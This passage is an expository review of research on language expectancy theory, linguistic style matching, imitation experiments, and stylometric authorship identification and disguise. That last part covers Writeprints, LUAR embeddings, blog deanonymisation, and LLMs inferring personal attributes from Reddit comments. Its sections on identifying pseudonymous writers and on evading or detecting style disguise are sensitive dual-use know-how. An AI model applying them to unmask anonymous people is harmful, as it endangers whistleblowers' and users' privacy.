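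Hamilton ran a larger test of the original claim about intense words. He gave 287 students at the University of Hawaii an article in favour of selling heroin legally to addicts, an idea that students there strongly opposed. The intense and mild versions made the same argument but differed in about one word in four. The intense version used "crimes" and "die horribly" where the mild one used "unpleasantries" and "pass away". The author was John or Joan Eldrege, described as either an assistant director of the US Drug Enforcement Agency with a doctorate or a former addict studying at a community college. That made eight combinations of wording, gender and credibility.

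The students noticed the difference in wording, rating the intense version about 5.8 on average and the mild version about 5.0 on a seven-point scale of intensity. But Hamilton found no significant evidence that intense language worked better for John and mild language worked better for Joan.

Hamilton found the predicted pattern for credibility only when the author was a man. John the official was more persuasive with intense language, and John the former addict with mild language. Hamilton attributed this to chance, partly because readers hadn't penalized the official for breaking a supposed norm by writing mildly. They rated his competence at 5.19 out of 7 when he wrote mildly and 5.20 when he wrote intensely. Hamilton may have dismissed the pattern too quickly, since a speaker could lose influence without seeming less competent. Still, a pattern that appeared only for male authors is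 weak support for a general rule.

Hamilton's failure to find a gender effect isn't decisive either. Even replacing a senior official with a former addict did not significantly change how much the article shifted readers' attitudes, so the experiment may have been unlikely to detect a subtler effect of gender.

Hamilton had another explanation for why intense wording has so little effect. The intense version seemed more intense to readers, which made it seem clearer, which made the author seem more competent, which made readers more likely to agree. Each step was only moderately strong, and the effect shrank at each one:

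$$0.38 \times 0.55 \times 0.68 \times 0.34 \approx 0.05.$$

He observed a correlation of 0.02 between intense wording and attitude change. Intense wording also made the author seem less trustworthy and less sociable. These findings can be explained without assuming that readers have different norms for different kinds of speakers.

Becky Stewart's thesis, from the same university and the same year, also found no effect of the speaker's gender on persuasion. She is a different Stewart from the one on the 1975 paper. Her adviser was Miller, the theory's co-author. She first asked 58 people about six topics and chose exercise because men and women found it about equally important and familiar. She then compared four levels of language intensity, using male and female speakers and respondents. Intensity and gender were mostly unrelated to attitude change and to how credible the speaker seemed.

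Two later tests did not support the original finding about women and intense words. The 1983 finding about aggressive strategies is better supported because the researchers checked what people expected. But it reflects what audiences expected of men and women in the early 1980s, so it would be a poor basis for advising a woman to write mildly today.

### Tests with online reviews

An anonymous review on a shopping site gives the reader no name, job or gender to base expectations on, so the reader has only an idea of how reviewers normally write. *Credibility of Anonymous Online Product Reviews* (Jensen, Averbeck and colleagues, 2013) used the theory to predict how wording would affect trust in such a reviewer. Its experimental reviews were all favourable and were based on real reviews of a digital camera.

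Some versions of the review mentioned the camera's drawbacks as well as its strengths. Readers found these reviewers more credible, and Jensen and colleagues classed the balance as a positive violation of expectations. Very emotional wording was a negative violation and made reviewers less credible. Readers who found the reviewer highly credible also thought better of the camera. The researchers concluded that even small violations can matter.

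But these results may have a simpler explanation. A reviewer who admits that a camera has faults gives readers a reason to believe the praise, and that reason would be just as good if every review on the site were balanced. To show that expectations cause the effect, researchers need to change what readers expect while keeping the kind of message the same.

Kim and Goodman (2023), in *Are Critics More Credible*, came closer to doing this. In twelve studies, they found that people generally considered negative reviewers less credible than positive ones. They argued that this was because most reviews are positive, so a negative one breaks the norm. When people didn't expect praise, as in reviews of a driver's licence office or a new brand, a negative review did not damage the reviewer's credibility. This is better evidence for the role of expectations than most of the work on intensity, although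 it concerns whether a review is favourable, which is only partly a matter of wording.

### The problem of circularity

When a doctor writes a forceful letter, a supporter of the theory can call the force a positive violation if the letter persuades people and a negative violation if it doesn't. Because this explanation fits either result, it can't predict whether the letter will persuade anyone.

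This happens in AURA Lab's own example, in which a respected physician uses vivid language to urge vaccination. AURA Lab says that the audience expects forcefulness from a doctor, but also that the strong wording is a positive violation. Both can't be true, because wording that people expect doesn't violate their expectations. It also isn't clear that people expect doctors to be forceful, since the patients whom Burgoon, Parrott and colleagues surveyed reported that their doctors relied more on unaggressive messages than on aggressive ones.

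Hamilton made the same point, arguing that listeners should think less of a speaker who breaks a norm, and that if they don't, there is little reason to believe a norm was broken. Burgoon, Jones and Stewart had also found no sign that listeners thought less of such speakers, but they held that the theory didn't depend on this effect. Their position is coherent, but the theory then needs other evidence that a violation took place.

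The best remedy is to measure expectations before measuring persuasion, so that the theory's prediction could turn out to be wrong. One group would rate how typical a piece of wording is for a certain kind of speaker, and how desirable it is. Typical wording would be within the bandwidth. Unusual wording would be a positive violation if the group found it desirable and a negative one if it didn't. Researchers would then test which messages persuade a second group.

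*Nonverbal Expectancies and the Evaluative Consequences of Violations* (1990) applied ratings of this kind to body language. People rated nine combinations of posture and distance for how typical, appropriate and desirable they were. Their expectations differed for attractive and unattractive people, but gender and status had only limited effects. Expectations about posture may not carry over to language, but the result is a good reason to measure what people expect of men, women and high-status speakers before building a theory on those expectations. In 1975, Burgoon and colleagues had assumed that people expect different language from credible and less credible speakers. The dissertation *Expectations, influence and evaluations* treats whether they do at all as an open question.

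A computer can also estimate how unusual a message is from the text alone. The American Marketing Association's *The Element of Surprise* describes a measure called syntactic surprise, which is how unexpected a message's sentence structure is on average. The Keller Center's *Surprising Syntax Sells* summarises tests with Facebook and Instagram advertisements for a fashion brand, in which moderately surprising sentences drew more interaction than very predictable or very surprising ones. The measure avoids the circularity because the score doesn't depend on whether the advertisement worked. But a sentence gets the same score whether a banker or a comedian writes it. To test language expectancy theory, researchers would need a separate score for each kind of speaker and a way to find out whether people like the surprise.

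Another common criticism was that the theory tried to explain and predict too much. Burgoon responded that its practical uses were compelling enough to outweigh this objection. But practical success doesn't solve the problem of circularity, because a campaign that follows the theory's advice may succeed for other reasons, such as a clearer message. Advice can still be useful before anyone knows why it works.

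### Norms for speakers and the style of the reader

Language expectancy theory is easily confused with expectancy violations theory, which Judee Burgoon developed. McGraw Hill's *Expectancy Violations Theory* explains that Burgoon's theory began with nonverbal behaviour, such as how close people stand when they talk, and that researchers later applied it to verbal messages. Bidol (1996), in *Effects of Expectancies and Physician Verbal Messages on Gay/Lesbian/Bisexual Patients' Satisfaction*, notes that both theories predict stronger effects, good or bad, from violating expectations than from meeting them.

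Expectancy violations theory is mainly about encounters between people, and gives a large role to how rewarding the other person is to be with. People may welcome a colleague they like standing unusually close, but dislike the same behaviour from a stranger. Language expectancy theory is mainly about attempts to persuade, and about shared norms for how certain kinds of speakers should use language.

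Neither theory predicts that people are more easily persuaded by messages in their own style. Hamilton didn't collect any of his students' writing, and every student in the same condition read the same article. Under the theory, he needed to know only how the students thought an official or a former addict should write, not how they wrote themselves. The two can be very different, as when someone who never uses capital letters still wants them in a letter from a lawyer.

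Copying the reader's style could therefore backfire. The clipped, lower-case version of Priya's request, which matched Sam's own style, would probably be unremarkable from a colleague. From an outside accountant, it might violate Sam's expectations, and Sam's own emails wouldn't show whether Sam would find it refreshing or careless. Communication accommodation theory, a separate line of research, deals with what happens when people move towards each other's style.

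Following the norm isn't necessarily the most persuasive choice either. A program that wrote exactly like a typical accountant would stay within the bandwidth, but according to the theory it would be less persuasive than an accountant who wrote in an unexpected way that Sam preferred. To find such a way, Priya would need to know what Sam likes and dislikes about accountants' writing. She might learn more by asking Sam than by analysing Sam's emails.

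## Measuring how people converge on each other's style, 1973 to 2014

Communication accommodation theory explains why people move towards or away from each other's style. The social psychologist Howard Giles began developing it in 1973 to explain why people change their accents depending on whom they are talking to. He and others later extended it to word choice, sentence structure, pitch and gestures. Unlike language expectancy theory, it compares a message with the other person's style.

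### Why people adjust their style

The theory, as summarised in *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (2023), is that people converge to reduce social distance and win approval. If Priya stops using capital letters when she writes to Sam, she may be trying to seem friendlier or less like an outsider.

People diverge when they want to keep their distance or assert an identity. A Welsh speaker might answer in a broader accent after an English visitor mocks the language, and a doctor might stay formal with a chatty patient. People can also overdo convergence, often because they are adjusting to a stereotype. Someone who speaks loudly and very simply to an older person may mean to help but sound condescending.

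The effect depends partly on why the listener thinks the speaker is converging. If Sam decides that Priya is copying him to get a later launch date, her lower-case reply may do her more harm than good. Brandt (2025), in *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, notes that people can judge convergence harshly when it seems insincere or inappropriate. The theory is therefore open to the same circularity as language expectancy theory, unless researchers ask listeners about the speaker's motive separately from whether they liked the speaker.

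### The language style matching score

The usual way to score how closely two people match is the language style matching (LSM) formula that Ireland, Slatcher and colleagues (2011) used in *Language Style Matching Predicts Relationship Initiation and Stability*. A program works out what percentage of each person's words belong to a category of function words, such as articles. If the two percentages are $a$ and $b$, the score for that category is

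$$\text{LSM} = 1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b+0.0001}.$$

The 0.0001 is there only to prevent division by zero when neither person uses the category. Ireland and colleagues averaged the scores for nine categories: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, conjunctions, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, common adverbs, negations and quantifiers (such as "much" and "few"). Here is a smaller example with three categories:

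| Category | Priya | Sam | Difference divided by sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 12% | 8% | 4/20 | 0.80 |
| Articles | 6% | 6% | 0/12 | 1.00 |
| Prepositions | 14% | 10% | 4/24 | 0.83 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.88** |

Priya and Sam differ by four percentage points on both pronouns and prepositions, but their pronoun score is lower because they use fewer pronouns than prepositions overall.

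The formula measures similarity, not convergence. Two people who have never communicated could score 0.88, and if two people do become more alike, the score doesn't show which of them changed. Researchers also use the name LSM for different calculations. *Introducing rLSM* (Müller-Frommeyer et al., 2019) identifies three, so scores from different studies aren't always comparable.

The score is also very noisy for short texts. Suppose that negations such as "no" and "not" make up 1.5% of both Priya's and Sam's words. If each writes a 50-word email, there is about a 50% chance that exactly one email will contain a negation, which gives a score of almost 0, and about a 22% chance that neither will, which gives a perfect score of 1. If they each wrote 1,000 words, their average score for negations would be about 0.85.

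One excerpt from the speed dates that Ireland and colleagues studied shows how much a single word can change the score. The woman used one negation ("No, the wrong word") in about 53 words, and the man used none in 40, so their score for negations was almost 0. If one of his words had been "not", it would have been 0.86, and the average over all nine categories would have risen by nearly 0.1.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested whether people's replies matched the previous turn better than randomly chosen turns from the same collection did. Real replies matched significantly better in eight of the nine categories in radio interviews (averaging 48 words a turn), five in everyday dialogues by English learners (about 13 words), and only one in film scripts (about 11 words). Turn length probably explains only part of this difference,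 since screenwriters invent both sides of a conversation.

### Matching and liking

In *Linguistic Style Matching in Social Interaction*, Niederhoffer and Pennebaker (2002) found that people matched each other's style both over whole conversations and from one turn to the next, but that matching was unrelated to how participants or outside judges rated the quality of the conversation. They studied pairs of students in online chat rooms, with 130 students in one experiment and 32 in another, and transcripts of President Nixon's Watergate conversations with three aides. They proposed that matching reflects how engaged people are with each other, so two people having a bitter argument might match closely because each is paying attention to what the other says.

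Ireland and colleagues transcribed 40 four-minute speed dates between students and compared style matching with whether both people wanted to meet again. Each person spoke about 429 words on average. Both people wanted to meet again after six of the 18 dates with above-median matching (33.3%), compared with two of the other 22 (9.1%), so the comparison rests on eight successful dates. The researchers had also chosen the 40 dates to cover a wide range of quality, which may make the link look stronger than it would among ordinary dates.

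A second study used ten days of instant messages from 86 couples. Three months later, 76.7% of the couples with above-median matching were still together, compared with 53.5% of the others. People didn't seem aware of the similarity in either study. The matching score had almost no correlation with how much speed daters felt they had in common (0.06) or with how satisfied the couples were (0.11).

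These results could have several explanations other than matching making people like each other. For example, people who are interested in each other may talk more, and longer texts tend to produce higher matching scores because they are less noisy. Ireland and colleagues controlled for word count, and the link remained in both studies.

Discussing the same subject can also raise the score, since topic affects the use of some function words. Almost every speed-dating pair covered the same topics, such as their courses and home towns, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Language of Young Love*, so topic is unlikely to explain that result. It could still have affected the couples' scores, because they wrote about whatever they liked.

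Another possibility is that people with similar backgrounds both write alike and like each other. Ireland's dissertation, *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking*, tried to separate this from convergence during the conversation. It also considered whether people like those who talk in a typical way because typical speech is easier to process. In four-minute conversations in person, both men and women were more interested in partners whose style converged with theirs. Men were also more interested in women whose usual style was already similar to their own. In eight-minute online chats, matching was linked to interest only for men, so the finding for women did not replicate in writing, the setting most relevant to messages like Priya's.

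Even where matching and liking are linked, the liking could come first. Ireland and Pennebaker had earlier found that people match each other more during happier periods of a relationship, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *What mimicking one's language style may mean about the relationship* (2010). Similar backgrounds can't easily explain why the same two people match more at some times than at others, but happiness may well cause this. Ireland and colleagues suspected that happiness and matching increase each other, but acknowledged that their data were only correlational.

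### Who adjusts to whom

If people converge to win approval, those with less power should converge more. An opposing theory is that powerful people adapt more because they want others to understand them. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, tested the first idea on 240,436 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,389 between lawyers and Justices at the US Supreme Court.

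They needed a measure that would show who was adapting and would ignore similarity that was there already. For each category of function words, they calculated

$$C = P(\text{reply has the category} \mid \text{message has it}) - P(\text{reply has the category}).$$

Suppose Sam sends Priya 100 messages and she replies to each one. Of these, 60 of Sam's messages and 70 of Priya's replies contain an article, and 48 of those 70 replies respond to a message that also contains one. Then $C = 48/60 - 70/100 = 0.10$. If Priya were equally likely to use an article whether or not Sam's message contained one, $C$ would be zero, however similar their overall rates were.

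At the Supreme Court, lawyers echoed Justices more than Justices echoed lawyers. Lawyers also adapted more to the Justices who eventually voted against them, whom they had more need to persuade. On Wikipedia, editors adapted more to administrators, who have extra powers such as blocking other users. But administrators also adapted to others more than ordinary editors did, the opposite of what Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues had expected.

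The reason seems to be that the community elects its administrators, and it elects people who were already more adaptable than other editors. Once promoted, administrators adapted less than they had before, while other people adapted more to them. The largest change came in the second month. Candidates who lost their elections adapted more afterwards. Comparing the same editors before and after an election is much better evidence than comparing two groups, because an editor's personality is unlikely to change suddenly on promotion.

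Message length is a more serious problem. A long message is more likely than a short one to contain an article, so if long messages tend to get long replies, articles will often appear in both even when nobody is copying anyone's style. The before-and-after comparison doesn't rule this out, because people may write longer or shorter messages after promotion. In *Not that much power*, Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018) accounted for length and similar features in two datasets and found that the effect of power disappeared or reversed. The claim that people adapt more to the powerful is therefore doubtful. The original signal was also weak. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained a program on one of their two settings to predict which of two people had higher status. In the other setting, it was right 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

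### Experiments that used deliberate imitation

The most direct way to test whether imitation has an effect is to instruct some people to imitate others. In the best-known experiment, van Baaren, Holland and colleagues (2003), in *Mimicry for money*, had a waitress repeat the orders of half her customers word for word. She got significantly larger tips from them than from the others. According to Loose Wire Blog's *Copy the customer, get a bigger tip* (2003), which relays a report in *Nature*, she gave the other customers a positive reply such as "Coming right up!", and repeating the order almost doubled the average tip, to nearly three guilders (about $1.20). In a second experiment, tips also rose above their pre-study level.

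Customers might have tipped more simply because they were glad the waitress had got their order right. In a follow-up, van Baaren made sure that customers whose orders weren't repeated also knew this, for example by having servers write the order down in front of them. Repeating the order still brought larger tips than writing it down or paraphrasing it.

Lelonkiewicz, Pickering and Branigan (2021), in *Does it pay to imitate?*, raise a different objection to the 2003 experiments. The published account doesn't report any check that the waitress otherwise treated both groups alike. She may have seemed curt to the customers whose orders she didn't repeat if she said less to them.

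Swaab, Maddux and Sinaceur (2011), in *Early words that work*, tested imitation in negotiations by online chat. In their first experiment, 66 business students in Thailand negotiated in pairs, one as a recruiter and the other as a job candidate, and earned points for the terms they secured. Some recruiters were told to copy the candidate's emoticons, jargon, grammar and abbreviations during the first ten minutes, and others during the last ten. A control group was told only to concentrate on its planning notes. The early imitators averaged 6,182 points, the late imitators 4,345 and the control group 4,691.

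Each group had only eleven pairs, and the difference between the early imitators and the control group just missed statistical significance. The recruiters' reports also make the result hard to interpret. The early imitators said they had copied their partner 35% of the time in the first ten minutes, but the late imitators, who weren't supposed to copy anyone yet, said 28%. Such a small difference seems unlikely to account for more than 1,800 points.

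The second experiment had better records because Swaab and colleagues kept the chat logs. In 24 pairs of Dutch and American executives, the early imitators copied about three expressions in the first ten minutes, and the late imitators about one. The early imitators again earned more (6,183 points against 4,758), and their partners trusted them more. But the experiment had no control group, so it can't show whether early imitation helped or late imitation hurt. Early imitators often repeated cheerful words such as "great", which might have won trust even if the candidate hadn't used them first. Late imitators tended to repeat words of agreement such as "ok", which they may have used when giving in. The early imitators' gains seem to have come at their partners' expense, because candidates earned 4,867 points when the recruiter imitated them early and 6,542 when the recruiter imitated them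 late.

Larger experiments with tighter controls have found weaker evidence that people respond better to a partner who copies their words. Lelonkiewicz and colleagues published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance, then asked 155 people to name pictures with an online partner that was really a computer program. If someone called a picture an "eraser", the program later either copied that word or used "rubber" instead, depending on which group the person was in. People whose words were copied rated the partner 5.60 out of 9 on average, against 5.57 in the other group. In an investment game afterwards, the copied group put an average of 25.9 of their 40 credits into a shared pool, against 25.5 in the other group. A second experiment, with 147 people, added personal introductions and still found no effect.

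These experiments were meant to replicate Lelonkiewicz's earlier work, in which imitation had improved people's ratings of the interaction in one experiment and their cooperation in another, but never both. Other researchers' results are also inconsistent. Lelonkiewicz and colleagues describe two studies from one laboratory with conflicting results on whether copying someone's sentence structure makes them more helpful. In another pair of experiments, such copying reduced liking in the first and had no reliable effect in the second.

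None of this directly refutes the restaurant or negotiation results. The picture-naming experiments could reliably detect only medium or large effects, and naming pictures with an unseen stranger may not feel much like a conversation. People in all these experiments copied orders, expressions, nouns or sentence structures. None of the experiments set out to change how often a partner used function words, so they don't test whether a higher LSM score would make anyone more liked or trusted. Lelonkiewicz and colleagues also excluded 25 people who had guessed some of their hypotheses, so their results are weak evidence about people who notice the imitation and who, according to accommodation theory, might start to question the motive.

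## Identifying and disguising writers at internet scale, 2006 to 2024

Computer scientists used the function words that psychologists were counting to measure how alike two people wrote, along with hundreds of other features, to tell writers apart. Blogs and forums gave them far more writing to study than earlier stylometrists had. The results also mattered to many more people, because someone who posts under a pseudonym and hides their internet address can still be recognisable by their writing style. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) quotes Daniel Domscheit-Berg, a former WikiLeaks spokesman, who admitted that a stylometry program would have shown that the same two people wrote all of the organisation's press releases, document summaries and correspondence.

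### Writeprints

In 2008 Ahmed Abbasi and Hsinchun Chen published Writeprints, a method that measured many writing habits at once. It had a basic set of 327 features, the same for every collection of texts, and an extended set of tens of thousands. Many of the extra features came from the collection itself, such as its most common misspellings, which could include one like Priya's "thats". Writeprints also gave each author a separate set of features. If one author never used a feature that another did, the program moved their profiles further apart.

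Writeprints could pick the right author out of 50 more than 90% of the time, but it was slow, and most of its tests used at least 23,000 words per author. Brennan and colleagues built a faster version with 557 fixed features:

| Kind of feature | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Function words | 403 | "the", "of" |
| Sequences of two or three characters | 59 | "th", "ing" |
| Single letters, digits and special characters | 57 | "e", "7", "%" |
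| Parts of speech | 22 | nouns, adjectives |
| Punctuation | 8 | semicolons, question marks |
| Length, capitals and vocabulary | 8 | average word length, share of words used only once |

Each passage becomes a point in a space with 557 dimensions. A program called a support vector machine then finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between one author's points and another's.

### Matching posts to 100,000 blogs

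Most earlier studies had compared no more than a few hundred authors. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) compared 100,000. They took three random posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and had a program work out which of the 100,000 blogs they came from.

Narayanan's blog post *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) explains why this might be possible. Some people prefer "since" and others "because", and knowing which one a writer prefers typically provides less than one bit of information (a bit is what the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides). Singling out one author among 100,000 takes

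$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits},$$

so a program would need at least 17 such habits, and in practice many more, because habits overlap.

Narayanan and colleagues used about 1,200 features, mostly from Writeprints but also including measures of how words group into phrases. To avoid matching posts by topic, they counted only function words and removed signatures and other text that the blogger might not have typed. They got the best results by combining two classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. One picked the blog whose features were closest to those of the anonymous posts, much as Delta does. The other learned weights for each blog that gave high scores to that blog's posts and low scores to posts from other blogs.

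The program's first guess was right 20% of the time, and the right blog was among its top 20 guesses 35% of the time. For bloggers with 40 to 50 signed posts, about twice the average, the first guess was right 30% to 35% of the time. A shortlist of 20 could be enough for an employer or a police force, which could then check where the suspects lived or when they had logged in.

The researchers also let the program give no answer when its confidence was low. This raised precision from 20% to over 80% but cut recall from 20% to 10%. At 80% precision, the program would name 12,500 of the 100,000 authors, 10,000 correctly and 2,500 incorrectly. A real search would produce more wrong names, because this test used closed attribution, in which the right blog is always on the list.

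A whistleblower is also unlikely to have a signed blog on the same subject as the leak. To test a closer case, Narayanan and colleagues found about 2,000 pairs of blogs whose owners had listed both on their Google profiles. They treated one blog in each pair as anonymous and looked for the other among all the rest. The first guess was right about 12% of the time. Declining to answer in some cases raised precision to over 50%, again with half the recall. Narayanan called the results "early lower bounds" and expected accuracy to improve.

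### How an authorship embedding works

Researchers had chosen Writeprints' features by hand. A neural network can instead learn from examples which patterns distinguish authors. A widely used example is LUAR, which Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*. They trained its best-known version as follows:

1. They gathered comments by a million Reddit users, each of whom had written at least 100.
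2. At each training step, the program picked 128 users at random and took two collections of comments from each, making 256 collections. Each collection had up to 16 excerpts from different comments, and each excerpt was 32 tokens long.
3. A network that had already learned to represent the meaning of sentences converted each collection into a list of 512 numbers.
4. The program compared each collection with the other 255, only one of which was normally by the same user. It then adjusted the network's weights so that this one would score higher than the rest.
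5. It repeated the process with new users.

This is called contrastive training. The score is the cosine similarity of two lists $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity.

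In step 4, training tries to increase the logarithm of

$$p = \frac{e^{s/0.01}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/0.01}},$$

where $s$ is the score of the matching collection and the sum covers the scores $s_k$ of all 255 others, including the match. Dividing by 0.01 makes small differences matter. If there were only one rival, with a score of 0.78 against 0.80 for the match, $p$ would be 88%. If the two scores were the other way round, $p$ would be 12%, and training would push much harder to change them.

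LUAR works much better with several texts than with one. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested LUAR on blogs before using it to score AI imitations of people. LUAR scored a same-author pair above a different-author pair 76% of the time with one post on each side of the pair, and 96% of the time with five.

An analyst also needs a threshold to get a yes-or-no answer. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) measured the distance between the embeddings in every training pair and used the median as the cut-off, counting closer pairs as the same author. That is reasonable when about half of the pairs share an author, but it would be useless for searching a forum because it would label about half of all pairs as matches. Even a threshold that wrongly accepted one pair in a thousand would produce about 50,000 false matches among 10,000 accounts,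 which form about 50 million pairs.

The 512 numbers also have no individual meaning, so an analyst who relies on LUAR can't say which habits two texts share, whereas Coulthard could show a jury spellings such as "meself" and "go2shop".

### When a shared topic looks like a shared style

Contrastive training rewards a network for picking up anything that an author's texts have in common, including their topics. To check for this problem, Rivera Soto and colleagues trained separate networks on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction, then tested each network on all three. They also tested a simple method that compares texts by their distinctive words and so mostly detects topic. The table shows how often the right author was among the top eight results. The three test sets had different numbers of candidates, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

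| Method | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Amazon | Tested on fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Reddit | 65.6% | 68.9% | 41.6% |
| Network trained on Amazon | 23.7% | 82.5% | 36.4% |
| Network trained on fan fiction | 12.1% | 28.9% | 50.9% |
| Distinctive words (best version) | 10.3% | 43.7% | 31.4% |

The Reddit network worked fairly well on unfamiliar kinds of writing, but the other two were poor at recognising Reddit users. Rivera Soto and colleagues attributed this partly to Reddit's size and variety. When people write about many subjects, their comments are harder to match by topic, so the network has to learn other features. They concluded that such models are generally not universal, although the U in LUAR stands for "universal".

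Another way to check is to hide the topic during training. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* describes training the same kind of network on text with all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs masked, which removed nearly half the words. The start of Priya's email would become "X for the X X. The X X X". The networks then had to find authors in unmasked text. Most did only slightly worse than networks trained on full text, and some did better. This is good evidence that they can recognise authors by something other than subject matter, although the masked text probably still held some clues to the topic.

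Cross-topic tests go further by making topic useless or even misleading as a clue to authorship. Wegmann and colleagues made it useless by taking different-author pairs from the same conversation. A stricter test also requires each same-author pair to cover two different topics, so a program that matches topics will do worse than chance. Researchers can also discourage topic matching during training. Wang describes a method that adjusts the similarity of two texts according to how many distinctive words they share.

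### Inferring age, sex and place

An analyst with no list of suspects may still want to know what kind of person wrote a text. Argamon, Koppel and colleagues suggested that inferring an author's demographics, personality and cultural background could help police narrow a search, or help companies learn what sorts of people like their products.

The traditional method resembles authorship attribution, but the categories are groups of people. A program is trained on texts by people whose age or sex is known and learns which features are more common in each group. The groups' writing usually overlaps heavily. If a feature appeared in 12% of women's messages and 10% of men's, finding it in a message would raise the probability that the writer was a woman from 50% to only about 55%. A program therefore has to combine many weak clues. Personality is even harder to study, because the correct answer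 usually comes from a questionnaire rather than a fact such as a date of birth.

Language models can also infer personal details from what people say about their lives. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight attributes: age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The first guess by OpenAI's GPT-4 was right about 85% of the time. When models could make three guesses, the best result was about 95%.

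The answers counted as correct were the researchers' own judgements, made after about 112 hours of reading the profiles. The researchers also knew which forum each comment came from, but the models weren't given this information. Staab and colleagues chose the forums because people were likely to reveal personal details there, so the models would probably infer less from a typical user's comments.

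One way to separate style from content is to ask whether a clue would remain if someone else reworded the text. In one of the study's examples, a commenter complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the person lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. That clue is content because it would remain after almost any rewording, as would a mention of a husband or a night shift. Rewording would remove regional slang and Priya's spelling of "realise", which suggests that she didn't learn to write in the United States.

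By this test, inferences about occupation, income, education and relationship status mostly rest on what people say, while those about location, age and sex can rest on what they say or how they say it. The 85% figure doesn't show how much the models relied on style, because the experiment didn't separate style from content. But the researchers put 872 of the 1,184 answers in the two easiest of five difficulty grades, which suggests that people often came close to stating the facts outright.

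Commercial anonymisation tools removed obvious personal details, but models could still infer location, age and other attributes from slang and context. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that people can make the same inferences, so the risk is not unique to language models. Cost still makes a difference, though. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models were 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than human readers.

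### Disguising one's own style

Brennan and colleagues ran the first large test of whether ordinary people can hide their style. They recruited 45 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant supplied about 6,500 words of existing formal writing, such as essays and reports. Participants then wrote 500 words about their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how. Finally, they read an extract from Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and described their day in its style. The whole task took about an hour.

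On undisguised writing, the fast version of Writeprints identified the correct author among 45 candidates about 83% of the time. On the disguised essays, it did only somewhat better than chance, and two simpler programs did no better than chance. When the researchers added McCarthy to the list of candidates, the programs attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him, though Writeprints made this mistake only about half as often as the others. Many participants had "dumbed down" their writing with shorter sentences and plainer words.

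These results overstated the effect of disguise. The researchers had split each person's existing writing into passages, trained the programs on some and tested them on others, so a test passage could come from the same essay as a training passage. The disguised essays, however, were on new subjects, so accuracy might have fallen a long way even if nobody had tried to disguise their style.

Wang, Juola and Riddell (2022), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, fixed this by adding a control group. All participants wrote about their neighbourhood, but 21 received no instructions about style, 27 had to hide theirs, and 17 had to imitate McCarthy. Choosing among ten candidates, a program identified the writers of 40% of the ordinary essays and about 20% of the disguised ones, where chance would be 10%. The groups were small. Hiding one's style worked better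 than imitation, the reverse of the original result. The journal version (2026) still supports the original conclusion that disguise helps, but says that the original experiment probably exaggerated how much because it had no control group.

### Detecting a disguise

Disguising one's writing style can also attract attention. In *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt trained a program to tell disguised writing from ordinary writing without identifying the writer. It scored 96.6% on a measure that combines precision and recall. It also recognised winning entries from Hemingway and Faulkner imitation contests as imitations, though less accurately.

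But the program may have partly been detecting differences between the writing assignments rather than disguise. The disguised texts described neighbourhoods or a day in the third person, while the ordinary ones were school essays and work reports. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, reviewed research on many kinds of deceptive writing and found that features which indicated deception in one collection failed to do so in texts about other subjects. They concluded that deception probably leaves no stylistic trace independent of content. The 96.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the program would detect disguise in, say, an anonymous complaint about an employer.

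There is better reason to think that a disguise is hard to keep up. In 2011 an American, Thomas MacMaster, wrote a blog called *A Gay Girl in Damascus* as a Syrian woman named Amina Arraf. Many readers and news organisations believed she was real until people investigated a report that the Syrian police had abducted her. Afroz and colleagues found that the blog was harder to recognise as disguised than the short essays, but easier to link to MacMaster with ordinary stylometry. He had made Amina's voice more natural, perhaps by letting more of his own habits into it. This is only one case, but long disguises also give an analyst more text to compare.

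### Disguise by machine before 2025

Early programs advised writers on what to change. Kacmarcik and Gamon, in *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*, used the Federalist Papers to estimate how much work this would take. About 14 changes per 1,000 words were enough to make a program attribute Madison's essays to Hamilton. However, they changed only the word counts the program used, not the essays themselves, and a writer might struggle to add several uses of "upon" without sounding odd.

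They also considered a stronger attack called unmasking, in which an analyst repeatedly removes the features that best separate two texts. Texts by different people still differ in many other ways, but if one person wrote both and altered a few habits in one, the analyst's program soon can't tell them apart. To defeat unmasking, a writer therefore has to change much more than the most obvious habits.

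Anonymouth, a program from Greenstadt's laboratory, suggested which words a writer should use more or less often. By the time of the replication, nobody was maintaining it, and it was practically unusable on a new computer.

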